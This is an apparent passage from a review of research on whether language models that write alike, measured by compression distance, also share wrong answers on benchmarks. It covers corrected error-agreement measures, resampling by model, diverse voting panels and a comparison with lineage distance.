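The first chance rate comes from the pair's error rates. For A and B, both 80% accurate, it is 0.04 / 0.36, or 11%. The second comes from the other 36 models. Suppose that on one question those models gave 30 wrong answers, 20 for option B and 10 for option C. Two of these answers drawn at random would match with probability (20 × 19 + 10 × 9) / (30 × 29), or 54%. Tieman and Markou average this probability over the questions, then apply the same correction as in kappa. They leave out the two models being compared so that the pair's own matches can't raise its chance rate.

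The next table shows how this handles popular distractors. It assumes that all the models are 80% accurate, that each question has four options, and that one distractor draws 75% of the wrong answers, so two wrong answers match 59% of the time. The middle column uses CAPA's assumption that all wrong options are equally popular.

| Pair | Same wrong answer, if at least one is wrong | Corrected, assuming equal popularity | Corrected, using the other models |
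|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models with independent errors | 6.6% | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Unrelated models that err only on the hardest third | 25.4% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| A and B | 25.7% | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Using the other models' answers reduces the measure to zero for the first pair, as it should. It doesn't correct the measure for the second pair, whose joint errors come from item difficulty. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that the measure still includes the effect of difficulty.

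### A modest association

Tieman and Markou ranked the 703 model pairs by compression score and by corrected share of matching wrong answers. They then correlated the two rankings, controlling for each pair's average accuracy, the gap between the two models' accuracies, and the difference in meaning between their answers. This partial correlation averaged −0.216 over the ten benchmarks, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122, and was negative on every benchmark. Pairs that wrote less alike therefore tended to share fewer wrong answers.

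The association is weak. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. The correlation ranged from −0.03 on GSM8K to −0.45 on Humanity's Last Exam. Item difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it, because the correlation was still −0.141 for agreement on items both models got wrong, a measure that excludes how often the two fail together.

Without the shuffling control, the conclusion would have been the opposite. With accuracy held fixed, pairs with a larger raw distance shared slightly more wrong answers (+0.101), as did pairs with a larger distance between shuffled answers (+0.150). Only the compression score correlated negatively with shared wrong answers (−0.148). Tieman and Markou suggest that models share vocabulary and formatting habits for reasons unrelated to how they solve problems. This explanation is plausible, but they also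 give the reversal as a reason for defining the measure this way, so the choice of measure drew on the outcome it was supposed to predict. A test on new models would be more convincing.

The correlation also depends on how they adjusted for accuracy. The −0.148 comes from adjusting for the ranks of the pairs' accuracies. When they used the accuracies themselves, the correlation shrank to −0.077, and its interval included zero. They prefer ranks because the relationship between accuracy and shared errors is not linear.

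### Other embeddings and compressors

The main analysis measured differences in meaning with MiniLM, a small embedding model that reads only the first 256 tokens of an answer. Tieman and Markou repeated the analysis with two stronger embedding models, which read almost every answer in full, and with three other compressors. Each figure in the table is the partial correlation between the compression score and shared wrong answers, with accuracy and meaning held fixed.

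| Compressor | MiniLM | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Qwen3-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMd | −0.216 | −0.128 | −0.106 |
| Context tree weighting | −0.163 | −0.078 | −0.064 |
| bzip2 | −0.101 | +0.006 | +0.009 |
| gzip | −0.070 | +0.059 | +0.067 |

With PPMd, a better measure of meaning halves the association. With gzip and the stronger embeddings, the association changes sign. The interval excludes zero in only five of the twelve cases, three of which use PPMd.

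The four compressors rank the pairs in nearly the same order (rank correlations with PPMd are between 0.91 and 0.96), so the association depends on fairly small differences in the ranking. To explain the pattern, Tieman and Markou point to a test on artificial sequences, where PPMd and context tree weighting made the best use of statistical patterns shared by two texts, while gzip depended more on exact repeats. The compressors that picked up more of these patterns also predicted shared errors better. This fits the theory that a better compressor gives a better distance, although four compressors are a small sample.

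Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors when the compression score was held fixed. With MiniLM, pairs that differed more in meaning shared slightly more wrong answers (+0.160), and with the stronger embeddings the correlation was closer to zero (+0.054 and +0.024). Meaning may still matter, because when only accuracy was held fixed, the correlations for the two stronger embeddings were −0.093 and −0.106, not far from the compression score's −0.148. The two measures overlap so much that holding one fixed leaves little variation in the other to test. With Qwen3-Embedding, the interval for the difference between the two measures' partial correlations included zero, so it's unclear whether the compression score predicts shared errors better than a good measure of meaning.

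A second version of the score gave steadier results. Some models write unusually and are therefore far from every other model, and some make unusual mistakes. If the same models do both, writing and failure will correlate even if how alike two particular models write has no bearing on the errors they share. Tieman and Markou therefore subtracted each model's typical level from the distances and from the shared errors, to test whether two models that write more alike than usual for each of them also share more errors than usual. The partial correlation was between −0.212 and −0.279 for every combination of compressor and embedding, and every interval excluded zero. This supports a link between similar writing and shared mistakes better than the headline result does.

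### Why 703 pairs are not 703 observations

Each of the 38 models appears in 37 pairs. If one model writes oddly, all 37 of its distances are large, so the 703 pairs aren't independent. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) notes that many social science analyses ignore this problem. It offers a correction for regressions on pairs and applies it to disputes between countries.

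Tieman and Markou show the effect on a simple average over all pairs. Let each pair's value be the sum of an effect for each of its two models and a part specific to the pair:

variance of the average = 4 × variance of model effects / number of models + variance of pair-specific parts / number of pairs

If the model effects account for 60% of the variation between pairs, close to the 58.6% found for the compression score, the standard error of the average is nearly five times what it would be with independent pairs. The 703 pairs then give about as much information as 31 independent observations. Going from 38 models to 76 would give about four times as many pairs, but would only halve the part of the average's variance that comes from the model effects, which is the larger part.

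Resampling by model takes account of this. A program draws 38 models at random from the original 38, with repeats allowed, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then forms all pairs of different models in the sample and recalculates the partial correlation, including the adjustments. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If one model is responsible for a correlation, the results will differ greatly between samples with and without it, and the interval will be wide. Tieman and Markou checked the method on 300 simulated datasets with no true association. The interval wrongly excluded zero in 3% of them, below the 5% that a 95% interval allows.

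However, the headline interval, −0.309 to −0.122, reflects only how much the result varied between the ten benchmarks, and doesn't come from this resampling. The same 38 models and the same compression scores were used for all ten, so an accident in the choice of models could push all ten results in the same direction. The ten negative results are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each came from a different set of models. When Tieman and Markou resampled the models on each benchmark separately, the interval excluded zero on four: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, AGIEval and Humanity's Last Exam.

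Kim and colleagues report no correction of this kind for their larger regression. Their finding about architecture would probably survive one, because the effect was about 100 times its standard error and would still be clear if the standard error were 15 times as large. The company effect on HELM is less secure because it was less than five times its standard error. If the true standard error were two and a half times as large, the effect would be indistinguishable from zero.

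### Choosing five models for a vote

Tieman and Markou also tested whether the compression score can help someone choose a panel. They profiled each of the 38 models by which models it is unusually close to and which it is unusually far from. Two models with similar profiles count as near duplicates. From the profiles, they calculated a Vendi score for each of the 501,942 possible groups of five. This score is the effective number of different members in a group, from 1 to 5. They kept the 200 groups with the highest scores.

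They compared these with groups whose members had similar average accuracy and similar gaps in accuracy. They matched the groups on half of each benchmark's questions and scored them on the other half. Under majority vote, a group gives an answer only if at least three members agree on it.

| Per 100 questions | Groups chosen for diversity | Matched groups |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
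| No majority | 16.1 | 15.7 |

The diverse groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 0.35 to 2.17 per 100 questions. More than a third of the total reduction came from Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also gave 1.2 fewer right answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. Right answers rose on each of the other nine benchmarks, and wrong answers fell by an average of 0.9 per 100.

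The gain depends on the voting rule. When at least four members had to agree, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers mainly because they answered fewer questions. Groups chosen for differences in meaning did less well under majority vote. Their wrong answers fell by 0.26 to 0.48 per 100, depending on the embedding.

A good single model was often a better choice than a vote. The best member of each diverse group, chosen using half of the questions and scored on the other half, got an average of 84.7% right. Taking the most common answer, without requiring a majority, raised the vote's score to only 78.1%. Majority vote gave fewer wrong answers than the best member (11.4% compared with about 15.3%), but it left 16% of the questions unanswered. That may be worthwhile when a person can deal with the unanswered questions. Finding the best member also requires an answer key, while choosing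 a diverse group by compression score does not.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model in larger groups too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of its questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Among the models that missed a question, an average of 87% picked the same wrong option. A group's accuracy can also level off as the group grows, as Kohli's effective votes do. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that adding equally correlated models need not reduce the error rate to zero.

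Choosing models from different families brought a similarly small gain in the study by Gorbett and colleagues. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing accurate models can matter far more than choosing from different families.

### Lineage distance and shared errors

Tieman and Markou also checked whether PhyloLM, which infers family relationships from the first four characters of short completions, predicts shared errors. They ran PhyloLM's 128 maths prompts on the 30 of their 38 models that were still available. The table gives the partial correlations with accuracy held fixed. "Profile distance" is the distance between two models' profiles, the quantity they used to choose groups.

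| Measure | Also held fixed | Correlation with shared wrong answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyloLM distance | – | +0.017 | −0.040 to +0.073 |
| PhyloLM distance | Compression score | +0.023 | −0.031 to +0.077 |
| PhyloLM distance | Profile distance | +0.026 | −0.026 to +0.079 |
| Compression score | PhyloLM distance | −0.112 | −0.232 to +0.008 |
| Profile distance | PhyloLM distance | −0.216 | −0.272 to −0.161 |

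PhyloLM distance added no detectable information about shared errors beyond either compression measure. With PhyloLM distance held constant, the profile distance still predicted shared errors, but the interval for the compression score just included zero. When Tieman and Markou removed each model's typical level, pairs further apart by PhyloLM distance shared slightly fewer wrong answers (−0.086, interval −0.157 to −0.016). This association disappeared when they also held constant the matching version of the compression score, whose own correlation stayed at −0.270.

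Lineage may still be related to shared failure, because these distances may be a poor measure of lineage. Tieman and Markou could reach the models only through chat services, so the first four characters were mostly the opening of a reply. Models that start their replies with the same polite phrase will look close even if they are unrelated, and relatives that learned different openings will look far apart. The distances also depended considerably on the prompts, since the ranking of model pairs from the maths prompts had a correlation of only 0.60 with the ranking from Tieman and Markou's own 100 prompts. They don't report whether either set of distances grouped models known to share an origin.

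In contrast, Kim and colleagues found company and architecture effects on the Hugging Face leaderboard. That leaderboard contained many adaptations of the same models, while the 38 models came from 20 providers. Lineage effects are hard to detect with any measure when a sample has few closely related models.

Shared lineage could partly explain why the compression score works. The 38 models included more than one configuration of GPT-5.6 and more than one Granite model, and related models may write alike and make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou adjusted for accuracy and meaning but not for a shared developer or base model. Repeating the analysis without the related pairs would test whether similar writing predicts shared mistakes between models with no known connection.
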